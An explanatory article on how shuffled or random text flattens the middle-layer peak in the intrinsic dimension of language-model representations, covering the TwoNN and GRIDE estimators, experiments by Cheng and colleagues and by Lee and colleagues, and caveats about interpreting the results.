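# How shuffled or random text flattens the middle-layer peak in intrinsic dimension in language models

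## What is measured: intrinsic dimension, layer by layer

Intrinsic dimension is the estimated number of independent directions needed to describe a cloud of data points locally, even if the whole cloud is curved. In a transformer, the neural network behind most current language models, researchers measure it on the internal representations, which are long lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer as it predicts the next word. On ordinary text, the intrinsic dimension of these representations rises to a peak in the early-to-middle layers and then falls. Shuffling the words lowers or removes the peak when researchers compare representations across sequences, but raises it when they compare representations within a single long prompt.

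The layer profile is the curve of intrinsic dimension against layer number. The peak is the profile's main rise and fall on ordinary text, in the early to middle layers, and flattening means that this peak shrinks or disappears on shuffled or random input. The effect has drawn attention because some researchers interpret the peak as a sign that those layers process the meaning of the text. Shuffling breaks up the sentences but keeps the words, so researchers can use it to test that interpretation. The result depends a good deal, though, on which points they include in the cloud and how they estimate its dimension.

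### From text to a cloud of points

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in the models of roughly seven billion parameters that many of these experiments use. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in those models. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network (the multilayer perceptron) transforms each position by itself. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Every experiment uses the vectors from all the layers as its data, with x_i(ℓ) denoting the vector of token i after layer ℓ.

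The models work from left to right, so attention at position i can draw only on tokens 1 to i. In "The old dog slept by the warm fire", for example, the vector at "dog" does not depend on "slept" or "fire". Only the vector at the final token can draw on the whole sequence. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that it is also the only vector the last layer decodes to predict what follows the sequence. For both reasons, they use this last-token representation to represent the sequence.

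One vector has no dimension to estimate. Researchers need many, and they collect them in two ways.

A corpus-level cloud contains the last-token vector from each of thousands of sequences. Cheng and colleagues cut their texts into sequences of 20 words and built each cloud from 10,000 of them. Neighbouring points in the cloud come from different sequences that the model represents similarly.

A prompt-level cloud holds the vectors of all the tokens in one long prompt. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the first 1,024 tokens of each text, so every prompt gives a cloud of 1,024 points and its own layer profile. Neighbours are two positions in the same text, and the later one's context includes all of the earlier one's. This cloud can differ in shape from one that compares different texts,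 even at the same layer of the same model, because it captures how positions differ within a single text.

### Intrinsic and linear dimension

A loosely rolled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it: the distance along the sheet and the distance across. Rolling the sheet tighter does not change that. But no flat plane contains the whole roll, so describing it with straight axes takes three dimensions.

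The linear dimension is the number of straight axes needed to explain a fixed share of a cloud's variance. Principal component analysis finds these axes, which are perpendicular to one another, and ranks them by how much variance each explains. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, set the share at 99%. In the language models they examined, the intrinsic dimension was around 10 and the linear dimension around 1,000. A language model's cloud therefore resembles the rolled sheet, but with many more dimensions. It varies in few directions near any one point, but because it bends, many more are needed to describe the whole cloud.

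Lee and colleagues also give a reason to expect the cloud to vary in few directions. A modest vocabulary yields thousands of sentences made of a determiner, a noun and a verb, such as "the dog runs", but each sentence involves only three choices. If a model represents these sentences compactly, the cloud should vary in only about three ways. Estimating the intrinsic dimension tests this hypothesis.

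### The TwoNN estimator

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions has to be estimated, because we can't see its directions to count them. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced TwoNN, which estimates it from distances alone. For each point, TwoNN needs only the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest. The estimate is based on the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁, which is never below 1.

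The derivation uses the volume of a ball, which in d dimensions is ωr^d for radius r, where ω is a constant that depends on d. Consider two balls centred on the same point, one reaching its nearest neighbour at distance r₁ and the other reaching its second nearest at distance r₂. The inner ball has volume v₁ = ωr₁^d, and the shell between the two has volume v₂ = ω(r₂^d − r₁^d). If the points are scattered independently and with constant density, v₁ and v₂ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, with a rate equal to the density. Their ratio R = v₂ / v₁ has the probability density 1 / (1 + R)². The method is convenient because this distribution does not depend on the density of the points, so crowded and sparse regions of the cloud give the same distribution of ratios.

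The constant ω cancels as well, leaving R = μ^d − 1. The chance that R stays below a given value is 1 − 1 / (1 + R), and putting μ^d in place of 1 + R gives the cumulative distribution

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

Its slope, the probability density of a single ratio, is f(μ) = d μ^(−d−1). For N points with ratios μ₁ to μ_N, treated as independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ_i. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives N/d = Σ ln μ_i, and so

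d = N / Σ ln μ_i.

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.02, 1.03, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.12. Their natural logarithms are 0.0198, 0.0296, 0.0488, 0.0770 and 0.1133, which add up to 0.2884. Five divided by 0.2884 is 17.3, so the estimate is about 17 dimensions.

Ratios so close to 1 point to many dimensions because of how volume grows with radius. On a line, a ball must double its radius to double its volume, but in 17 dimensions an increase of about 4% is enough. With so much space just outside the nearest neighbour, the second nearest is usually only slightly farther away. By the same formula, half of all ratios lie below 2^(1/d), which is 1.023 for 30 dimensions and 1.017 for 40, so differences between high estimates depend on very small differences in distance.

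Five points are far too few in practice. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, correct the formula's small-sample bias by using N − 1 in the numerator. For the five ratios, this gives 13.9 instead of 17.3. With thousands of points, the two versions agree. If all the assumptions hold, the standard error of the corrected estimate is d / √(N − 2), or about 1% for a corpus-level cloud of 10,000 points and 3% for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the cumulative distribution instead of maximising the likelihood, and left out the 10% of points with the largest ratios because these can distort the fit.

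The main assumption of TwoNN is that the density of points is roughly constant from each point out to its second neighbour, though it can vary across the dataset. Facco and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 points from a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space and measured a dimension of 2.01. For points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube (with opposite faces joined, to avoid edges), they measured 14.09. High dimensions are harder to measure because a sample of fixed size becomes too sparse to fill the space. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) therefore advise treating TwoNN values above about 20 as lower bounds.

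### GRIDE and the choice of scale

Noise is a harder problem. Denti and colleagues drew 5,000 values of one random variable, used each value to place a point on a spiral in three-dimensional space, and added a little random noise to every coordinate. Apart from the noise, one number determines each position, so the dimension of interest is 1. TwoNN estimated 2.99 because the noise hides the curve at the tiny distances between a point and its two nearest neighbours.

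Their remedy is to measure further out. GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, replaces the first and second neighbours with the k-th and the 2k-th, so that μ becomes r_2k / r_k. The number k is the neighbourhood scale. The mathematics extends that of TwoNN. The new ratio is a product of steps from each neighbour to the next, r_(k+1) / r_k and so on up to r_2k / r_(2k−1). With constant density these steps are independent and each has a known distribution that depends on d. Combining them gives

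f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / ( B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1) ),

where B is the beta function, which here only supplies the constant that makes the total probability 1. At k = 1 the factor (μ^d − 1)^0 equals 1, B(1, 1) equals 1, and the exponent in the denominator shrinks to d + 1. What remains is d μ^(−d−1), the TwoNN density. For larger k there is no tidy formula for the best d, and a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most likely.

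Raising k makes the estimate steadier, as Denti and colleagues showed by simulation, and less sensitive to small-scale noise. But the density must then be roughly constant out to the 2k-th neighbour, and over longer distances the curvature of the cloud begins to affect the estimate. The usual compromise is to compute the estimate for a range of scales (1, 2, 4, 8 and upwards) and look for a plateau where it hardly changes. Cheng and colleagues picked the plateau by eye for each combination of model and corpus, then used the same k for all layers. For ordinary text they chose values from 16 to 128, most often 32. Halving or doubling k changed the shape of the layer profiles little.

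Notation varies between papers. Viswanathan and colleagues label the scale by the farther neighbour, so their setting of 4 compares the second neighbour with the fourth and corresponds to k = 2 in the formula above. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) also uses k for the farther neighbour.

Osman and colleagues show how a change of scale can alter what an intrinsic dimension estimate measures in language. They built corpus-level clouds of 10,000 passages, each cut off at a noun, and varied the number of different nouns in that final position. With 25 nouns, each noun ends 400 passages, so a point's 64th and 128th neighbours can both be the same noun in other contexts. In early and middle layers of the main model they tested, nearly all close neighbours were the same noun, so the estimate describes how context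 alters the representation of one word. With 1,000 nouns, each noun ends only 10 passages, so the 64 nearest neighbours must include other nouns, and the estimate describes the spread of the whole vocabulary. The same k can therefore measure different things in two datasets of equal size. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a separate, wider doubt in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* about whether common estimators track the true dimension of a representation at all.

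### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues first found the characteristic profile in image recognition. They applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks, the standard design for classifying photographs at the time, and found that the intrinsic dimension of the representations rose and then fell, a shape they called a "hunchback". In two of the three families of networks, the curves nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth, peaking at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through. By the last hidden layer, the dimension had fallen to between 12 and 25, and networks with a lower dimension there classified new images better.

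Two of their controls are also relevant to language models. In an untrained network with random weights, the profile was flat, so the hump comes from training rather than from the architecture. Linear dimension did not reveal the hump, since the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance followed qualitatively the same course in trained and untrained networks. In the last hidden layer of a trained VGG-16, that number was about 200, while TwoNN gave about 18.

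Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied the method to transformers. They mainly studied protein models, trained to fill in missing amino acids, and image models, which predict images pixel by pixel. Dimension in the protein models peaked in roughly the first third of the layers, at about 20, 25 and 32 for the small, medium and large versions, then fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7. In the image models it peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, and in the two larger ones it rose again to a shallower second peak. Here too the curve was flat before training, and the early peak was the first feature to emerge. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence instead of using only the last token's vector. Their results for language were only preliminary. GPT-2-XL showed no second peak like that of the image models,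 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed three peaks.

Cheng and colleagues then studied language systematically, running five openly available models (Llama, Mistral, OLMo, OPT and Pythia) on novels, Wikipedia articles and a broad mixture of web text, books and code. In every model the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens, though each vector had 4,096 entries. The main peak usually began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. OPT's peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second rise near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo, where it was just as high.

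The two transformer studies differ on where in the network meaning emerges. Valeriani and colleagues found the information most useful for classifying proteins and images in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues place the corresponding stage of language processing at the peak, and suggest that averaging over tokens may partly explain the difference.

Cheng and colleagues define the end of a peak as the first inflection point after the maximum, the layer where the descent stops getting steeper and begins to level out. The start is the layer on the way up where the curve matches its height at the end. (They describe it as "the last layer before the maximum" at or above that height, which taken literally would be the layer next to the maximum. The broad peaks they report make sense only if the start is where the rising curve first reaches that height.) Because the rule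 depends on the shape of the curve, it works on a clear hump but is hard to apply when the profile is flat.

### Three ways to disrupt a text

Coherent text is ordinary text in its original word order. Experimenters can disrupt it to different degrees, and each treatment preserves different features of the text. The table shows made-up results of applying each treatment to the same short sentence.

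| Treatment | Result | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent text | The old dog slept by the warm fire | Everything |
| Within-sequence shuffling | fire the by old slept the dog warm | The words of the sentence, and so which words occur together |
| Corpus-wide shuffling | of the said in a ship the was | Only how common each word is overall |
| Random-token text | tungsten -ably Oslo vex ; harp ledger -ion | Not even word frequencies, only the vocabulary |

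Within-sequence shuffling reorders the words of each sequence separately. This destroys the grammar, but a reader can still tell that a sentence was about, for example, a dog and a fire. Lee and colleagues shuffle short artificial sentences this way, while Viswanathan and colleagues shuffle whole 1,024-token prompts, so tokens can end up far from their original positions.

Cheng and colleagues use corpus-wide shuffling, which mixes all the tokens of a corpus before cutting it into sequences. Common words such as "the" and "of" stay common, but the words in each sequence come from unrelated places and share no topic. A change in dimension could therefore come from the loss of grammar, the loss of topic or both. Within-sequence shuffling keeps much of the topic, so that loss is a less likely cause of any change.

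Random-token text departs further from real writing than shuffled text does, because the experimenter draws tokens from the model's vocabulary with equal probability. Rare words and word endings therefore come up as often as "the". In a related treatment, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the word order and replaced 10% to 100% of the words with random ones.

A last quantity measures how badly any of these treatments disturbs a model's predictions. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before it appeared:

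surprisal of x_i = −log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)).

If a model gives "fire" a probability of one half after "The old dog slept by the warm", the surprisal of "fire" is 0.69 in natural logarithms. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. Training reduces the average surprisal over all the tokens of a text, so a better language model has a lower average surprisal on text like its training data.

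## Shuffled corpora in five language models

The main evidence that shuffling flattens the peak comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran ordinary and shuffled text through the same five models and compared how intrinsic dimension changed across the layers. The models were OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B from Meta, Pythia-6.9B from EleutherAI, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Mistral-7B from Mistral AI. The number in each name is the approximate parameter count in billions.

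All five models have the same basic design, number of layers and vector length, but they differ in details such as how they encode word order. OPT adds a separate vector for each position to its input, while the other four rotate vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on the position. The agreement among the five makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk of one training run, although models this similar are not independent tests.

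### The design

The text came from BookCorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and a small public sample of the Pile (a mixture of web text, books and code). Cheng and colleagues chose these corpora to stand in for the models' training data, so that the coherent text would resemble it. The developers of OPT, Pythia and OLMo have published what they trained on, but Meta and Mistral AI had not done so for Llama 3 and Mistral, so the resemblance can only be assumed for those two models.

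The researchers drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each corpus, in five non-overlapping parts of 10,000. They counted tokens as the corpus divides them, roughly by word, rather than by each model's own vocabulary. Sequences could end mid-sentence. The researchers also drew the same number of sequences from each corpus after corpus-wide shuffling. Five models, three corpora, two kinds of text and five parts make 150 clouds of 10,000 points at every layer. Comparing the five parts shows how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, and the main plots have bands of two standard deviations on either side of the average.

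The coherent and shuffled clouds come from the same model weights and have the same number of points, the same sequence length and nearly the same mix of final tokens. Differences in any of these could affect the estimate. The final tokens match closely because a sequence can end anywhere in the text, so its last token is drawn at roughly the corpus's overall frequencies, whether or not the text is shuffled.

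Matching the final words of the coherent and shuffled passages removes a known source of error. Osman and colleagues compared clouds of passages ending in nouns with clouds of passages ending in prepositions. The nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer when the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When each class had 25 words, with 400 passages for each word, the prepositions had the higher dimension. A richer set of final words can't explain a difference between coherent and shuffled clouds, although Cheng and colleagues did choose the neighbourhood scale k separately for the two kinds of text.

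### The two sets of curves

On coherent text, all five models have the main peak, though OPT's comes much later than the others'. OPT is also the only one of the five that adds position vectors to its input. Cheng and colleagues do not connect the two facts, and one model would not be enough evidence to show that they are related.

Within each model, the peak starts at nearly the same layer for all three corpora, but its height varies. Cheng and colleagues plot the exact heights but give only the order of magnitude in the text. Pythia and OPT reach the highest values. BookCorpus gives a lower peak than the Pile or WikiText in every model. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because BookCorpus contains only novels, which makes it the least similar to the models' training data.

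The late peak is less consistent than the middle-layer peak. Cheng and colleagues saw it in all five models but did not analyse it further. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) repeats the measurement on coherent WikiText sequences, again in five parts of 10,000, but with TwoNN instead of GRIDE. Every model in that study had a peak in its middle layers, but only OLMo, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen models had another near the end. The main peak on ordinary text therefore does not depend on using GRIDE.

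Cheng and colleagues report that the dimension stays low in every layer on shuffled text. In the middle layers it is lower than for coherent text, and the shuffled estimates hardly vary between the five parts, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the gap. Even the BookCorpus peaks, the lowest of the three, are well above the shuffled values. If the dimension is low in every layer, shuffling must also lower the late peak, and an explanation of the flattening that applies only to the early and middle layers would be incomplete.

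The drop in intrinsic dimension on shuffled text suggests that the middle layers separate sequences by distinctions that depend on order and context, such as who did what to whom, and separate one jumble of words from another much less. In one sense shuffled text is more varied than real text, because neither grammar nor topic limits which words can appear together, and far more sequences are possible. If the models represented every difference between sequences along its own direction, shuffling should raise the dimension rather than lower it.

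### Whether the peak disappears or only shrinks

Cheng and colleagues describe the size of the effect in several ways. In their introduction, they call the peak "significantly reduced" on random text, meaning the shuffled corpora, not tokens drawn with equal probability. In their results, they write that the dimension "remains low", and later they refer to an "absence of peaks". But in an appendix they compare the BookCorpus peaks with the "shuffled ID [intrinsic dimension] peaks", which suggests that a peak remains.

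Summaries of the result tend to give the stronger version. Cheng (2025) wrote in a Bluesky thread announcing the work that the peak "collapses on shuffled text". Kowshik and Loftus (2024) write in the course notes *Transformer Stages* that the high-dimensional phase disappears on random text.

These descriptions can be reconciled. Any curve that isn't perfectly flat has a highest point, so "shuffled ID peaks" may refer only to the maximum of a low curve. Showing that a peak is absent requires a criterion, such as a minimum height above the surrounding layers, and Cheng and colleagues do not set one. They also do not quantify how high the shuffled curve rises relative to the coherent one.

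"Shrinks" is therefore the safer word. The choice affects the interpretation somewhat, because a hump that survived shuffling would have to come from something shuffling preserves, such as word frequencies.

It is also unclear whether shuffling changes the intrinsic dimension in the earliest layers. Cheng and colleagues state that shuffled text has a lower dimension in the middle layers, but they make no separate claim about the first few. Before the first attention step, the original and shuffled clouds should have about the same dimension, because the vector at the final token holds no information about the 19 tokens before it. Each cloud is just a collection of final tokens, with nearly the same frequencies in both. A real difference can develop only as attention adds context, and the researchers do not report how many layers that takes.

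### Training, model size and longer sequences

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the peak in partly trained models, models of other sizes and longer sequences. Most of this work concerns the peak on coherent text and does not extend the shuffling result.

| Experiment | Models | Corpora | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | All five | All three | Yes |
| Stages of training | Pythia-6.9B at steps 512, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 | All three | None reported |
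| Model size | Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B | WikiText | None reported |
| Sequences of 128 tokens | Pythia and OPT | The Pile | Not stated |

EleutherAI released copies of Pythia saved at intervals during training, which show how the peak develops. At step 512 the profile is quite flat. During later training, the dimension stays the same in the first layers but tends to rise in the others, and the central peak appears. The profile settles between steps 16,000 and 64,000, less than halfway to the final step, 143,000. The similarity in the early layers here is between stages of training, not between coherent and shuffled text.

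Cheng and colleagues write that the peak does not exist in untrained models. However, the earliest checkpoint they list had completed about 0.4% of its training and may well have learned something simple, such as which words are common. The claim that the peak grows during training is better supported, because it is based on the whole series of checkpoints.

The peak is also higher in larger models. It grows far more between the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia than between the 6.9-billion and 12-billion ones. Longer vectors explain only part of this, since the peak's height does not change in proportion to vector length, which increases by 60% in the first step (from 2,560 to 4,096 entries) and by 25% in the second (to 5,120). The researchers report only coherent text for the small and large versions, so it remains unclear whether shuffling lowers the peak as much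 in those models.

Twenty tokens is also shorter than many sentences. Cheng and colleagues repeated the Pile experiments on Pythia and OPT with sequences of 128 tokens and obtained "very similar results", but they report this in a footnote and do not say whether the repeat included shuffled sequences. The evidence for the flattening therefore comes from sequences of 20 tokens in models of about seven billion parameters.

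### From flattening to linguistic processing

Cheng and colleagues infer from the shuffled curves that a high peak depends on the network processing language meaningfully. They infer from the stages of training that the peak reflects structure the model has learned. They also propose that the peak marks the layers where a model first completes a full syntactic and semantic analysis of its input. They state this firmly in the abstract and more cautiously ("might mark") in the body of the paper.

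Shuffling alone supports only the claim that the dimension of the middle layers depends on how the words are arranged. The same network, with the same weights, gives a higher dimension for coherent text than for shuffled text with the same word frequencies, so neither the architecture nor the vocabulary is enough to produce the full peak. Corpus-wide shuffling cannot show which feature of the arrangement matters, because it removes grammar, topic and stock phrases such as "in front of" all at once.

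The shuffling results alone don't show that the peak depends on meaning as well as word arrangement. Shuffled text is incoherent, but it is also unlike almost anything in the models' training data, and that unfamiliarity alone might lower the dimension. Cheng and colleagues cite unfamiliarity to explain the low BookCorpus peaks. The finding also applies only to corpus-level clouds, because shuffling has the opposite effect on the prompt-level clouds that Viswanathan and colleagues measured.

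Results from different stages of training, not from shuffling, show that the structure is learned. It would be useful to run shuffled text through the partly trained copies of Pythia as well. If the gap between coherent and shuffled text widened as the model learned, the two lines of evidence would directly support each other.

Cheng and colleagues base their claim about syntax and meaning on neighbour comparisons and probing tasks, both with coherent text. They found each sequence's nearest neighbour in one layer and checked how near it ranked in another. Sequences that are neighbours at the peak tend to be far apart in the first layer, which suggests that the peak layers no longer group sequences by their surface form. The peak layers of different models group sequences in similar ways, although some layers outside the peaks do too. For the probing tasks, they trained a small neural network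 on each layer's vectors to detect a property of the sentence. Its accuracy on surface properties falls around the start of the peak, while its accuracy on word order and sense is at or near its highest within the peak.

| Probing task | What the small network has to detect | Accuracy through the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | Drops sharply from about the start of the peak |
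| Word Content | Which of 1,000 listed words the sentence contains | Drops after the first few layers, then recovers after the peak |
| Bigram Shift | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | Generally levels off within the peak |
| Coordination Inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | Generally levels off within the peak |
| Odd Man Out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | Generally levels off within the peak |

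Bigram Shift, the task closest to the shuffling experiment, tests for a swap of two adjacent words, which is a very mild form of shuffling. These swaps are easiest to detect in the models' vectors from the peak onwards. Shuffling thus lowers the dimension in roughly the layers where disordered words first become easy to detect, which fits the proposed interpretation.

Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments, and accuracy again levelled off within the peak. Intermediate layers also predict people's brain responses to language better than output layers do. Cheng and Antonello (2024) set out to explain this pattern in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*.

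Some probing results weaken the case a little, because accuracy on syntax and sense stays high after the peak even as the dimension falls. A layer therefore does not need a high dimension to hold this information. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as where the model extracts the information, with later layers passing it on.

They also dropped five tasks from the collection. Three of these tested tense and whether subjects and objects are singular or plural, and accuracy on them was close to its maximum across the layers. They suspected that accidental cues in the data made these three tasks too easy. If that suspicion is wrong, some grammatical information is available well before the peak.

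According to their description of the method, Cheng and colleagues ran one control in the probing work by shuffling the labels of the examples and leaving the words in order, though at one point they call it "the shuffled corpora ablation". The small networks performed at chance on this control, which confirms that they were not simply memorising arbitrary answers. The control does not test how the language models process shuffled text.

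### Peaks and prediction

If the peak reflects useful processing, better language models might be expected to have more pronounced peaks. Cheng and colleagues point out that peaks are absent in two situations where they consider predicting the next token impossible: a trained model reading shuffled text, and an untrained model reading ordinary text. ("Impossible" is a little strong for shuffled text, where a model can still do better than chance by favouring common words.)

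They then looked for the same relation among trained models reading coherent text. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, they compared the average surprisal with the height of the peak and with the layer where it starts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Higher peaks went with lower surprisal, meaning better prediction, but the correlation was only −0.46 (p = 0.09). Unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9 times in 100. Surprisal correlated more clearly with the layer where the peak began (0.65, p = 0.01), and was lower when the peak began earlier. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes its analysis early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

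The p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because there are only fifteen points and they are not independent, with each model appearing three times. OPT strongly influences the result for the starting layer, since its peak begins about ten layers later than the others, which all begin close together. OPT also fits poorly with Cheng's summary on Bluesky that better models have "higher, earlier" peaks. Its peak is one of the two highest, which would suggest a good language model, but it also begins the latest, which would suggest a poor one.

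All these relations are correlational. Cheng and colleagues propose testing whether the expansion in dimension contributes to language processing by removing layers inside and outside the peak, or by limiting the dimension of particular layers while the model processes text.

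## Artificial sentences with a known number of free choices

Corpus-wide shuffling removes several features of text at once. To narrow down which of them the peak depends on, Lee and colleagues generated sentences from a template, which let them control how many independent choices went into each one. The sentences are all about the same kinds of things, so shuffling them doesn't remove differences in topic. Lee and colleagues first posted the study in 2024 and published a revised version in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2025.

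### The grammar and the coupling factor

The main experiment uses 17-word sentences that all follow one pattern, in which a person does something to an animal and then something to another person. Four words never change, three of them "the" and one "then". For every other slot, Lee and colleagues drew a word from a list of 50, such as jobs, colours or things people do to animals. They wrote the lists with the help of GPT-4 and restricted them so that the sentences would make sense. For example, the first verb can be "walks" but not "types", because its object is an animal.

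They count 12 free choices in a sentence, enough for 50^12, or about 2.4 × 10^20, different sentences. (Their printed template has 13 variable slots, so one of the two numbers must be off, but this matters little when comparing one dataset with another.)

Lee and colleagues reduced the number of free choices by making neighbouring slots share one. The coupling factor is the number of slots that share each choice. (They write it as k, which is unrelated to the neighbourhood scale k.) At a coupling factor of 3, the first quality on the list always appears with the first nationality and the first job, the second with the second, and so on. If "excellent", "Italian" and "chef" have the same position on their lists, "excellent French chef" can never occur. Coupling factors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 leave 12, 6, 4 and 3 free choices respectively. Every word keeps its 1-in-50 chance of filling its slot,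 so word frequencies stay the same.

The table shows one sentence built from the published lists, with made-up pairings. Each pair of parentheses encloses the words that a single choice determines and any fixed words between them.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Coherent, coupling factor 1 | The excellent Italian chef feeds the tiny silky yellow lion then admires the tall reliable Thai surgeon |
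| Coherent, coupling factor 3 | The (excellent Italian chef) (feeds the tiny silky) (yellow lion then admires) the (tall reliable Thai) surgeon |
| Shuffled within the sequence | lion the tall Italian then silky surgeon feeds excellent the yellow Thai chef admires the tiny reliable |

The eight datasets are a coherent and a shuffled version for each of four coupling factors. Each has 50,000 sentences, split into five parts of 10,000. Lee and colleagues built corpus-level point clouds from the last-token representations and estimated their intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. For comparison, they did the same with 16-word passages from the Pile.

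Shuffling removes little information from these sentences. The word lists hardly overlap (only "pilot" and "therapist" are on both lists of jobs), so nearly every word belongs to only one slot. Someone who knew the template could put almost any shuffled sentence back in order and work out who admired whom. The shuffled sentences therefore differ from one another in at least as many ways as the coherent ones. If their intrinsic dimension is lower, it is probably because the model does less with those differences. However, shuffling also changes which words end the sentences, and Osman and colleagues found that this alone can shift the estimate.

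### Opposite effects on the two dimensions

Shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear dimension. Lee and colleagues call the fall in intrinsic dimension "shuffling feature collapse". They found it in seven Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. An older maximum-likelihood estimator, which also uses distances to near neighbours, gave almost the same results as TwoNN.

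In the three Pythia models that Lee and colleagues followed through training, the intrinsic dimension of shuffled sentences ended up low and nearly the same in every layer, while that of coherent sentences differed widely between layers. Shuffling therefore flattens the layer profile even when each sentence keeps all its words and had no topic to begin with. This makes the loss of word order the main candidate for explaining at least part of the flattening that Cheng and colleagues saw in natural text.

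The two measures can move in opposite directions because one describes the whole cloud of vectors and the other describes only the area around each point. Shuffling lets any word appear next to any other, which spreads the vectors across more linear dimensions, but the vectors near any one point vary in fewer ways.

When coupling leaves fewer free choices, both dimensions fall. For coherent text, the four coupling factors are in the same order in every layer. Shuffled text has the same order, but the four curves are much closer together. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model cannot combine the words of such unfamiliar text into a meaning, but still retains some of the surface variety.

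By the end of training, the intrinsic dimension of coherent text was about 25 higher at a coupling factor of 1 than at 4, in models of different sizes. The two datasets differ by only nine free choices, so the estimate does not rise by one for each choice. A single choice among 50 animals can add several dimensions, because animals differ in size, tameness, habitat and much else, and a model can represent several of these properties at once. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a finite set of sentences is not a continuous surface, and they interpret the estimate as the dimension the points would have if they had come from one. The known number of choices is therefore useful for ranking datasets but not for calibrating the estimator.

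The artificial sentences also suggest that a new combination of words is not enough to collapse the intrinsic dimension. Pythia's training data almost certainly contains no sentence about an excellent Italian chef who feeds a silky yellow lion, yet sentences like this still produce a high intrinsic dimension. An unfamiliar word order might be enough to cause the collapse, but this experiment cannot separate its effect from that of a loss of meaning.

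### Dimension and compressed file size

Lee and colleagues propose that linear dimension reflects a dataset's form (how many different word combinations it contains), while intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. To measure form, they compressed each dataset with gzip, a common file-compression program, and recorded the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a dataset with few combinations gives a small file. The compressed size is a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the data, which no method can compute in general. They did not measure meaning, because researchers have no agreed way to do it, but they assume that shuffling reduces it.

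The table gives the Spearman correlations between compressed size and each dimension, averaged over layers, for the eight datasets of 17-word sentences.

| Model | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-70M | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.48 | 0.98 |
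| Pythia-12B | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.02 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.29 | 0.90 |

Elsewhere in the study, Lee and colleagues give slightly different correlations for the Pythia models. Those for intrinsic dimension lie between −0.20 and 0.05, and those for linear dimension between 0.86 and 0.96, apart from 0.47 for the 70M model and −0.50 for the 160M model. In both sets of values, linear dimension follows the compressed size closely in most models.

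The evidence that intrinsic dimension is unrelated to form is weaker. With only eight datasets, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Coupling reduces both the compressed size and the intrinsic dimension, while shuffling increases the size and reduces the dimension, so these opposite trends also cancel out. When Lee and colleagues pooled sentences of different lengths, intrinsic dimension correlated with compressed size at 0.5 to 0.6 in three Pythia models, compared with 0.9 or more for linear dimension.

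They would expect some correlation, because in coherent text more word combinations also mean more possible meanings. This leaves only the shuffled datasets to separate form from meaning, so the proposal that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning depends almost entirely on the assumption about what shuffling removes.

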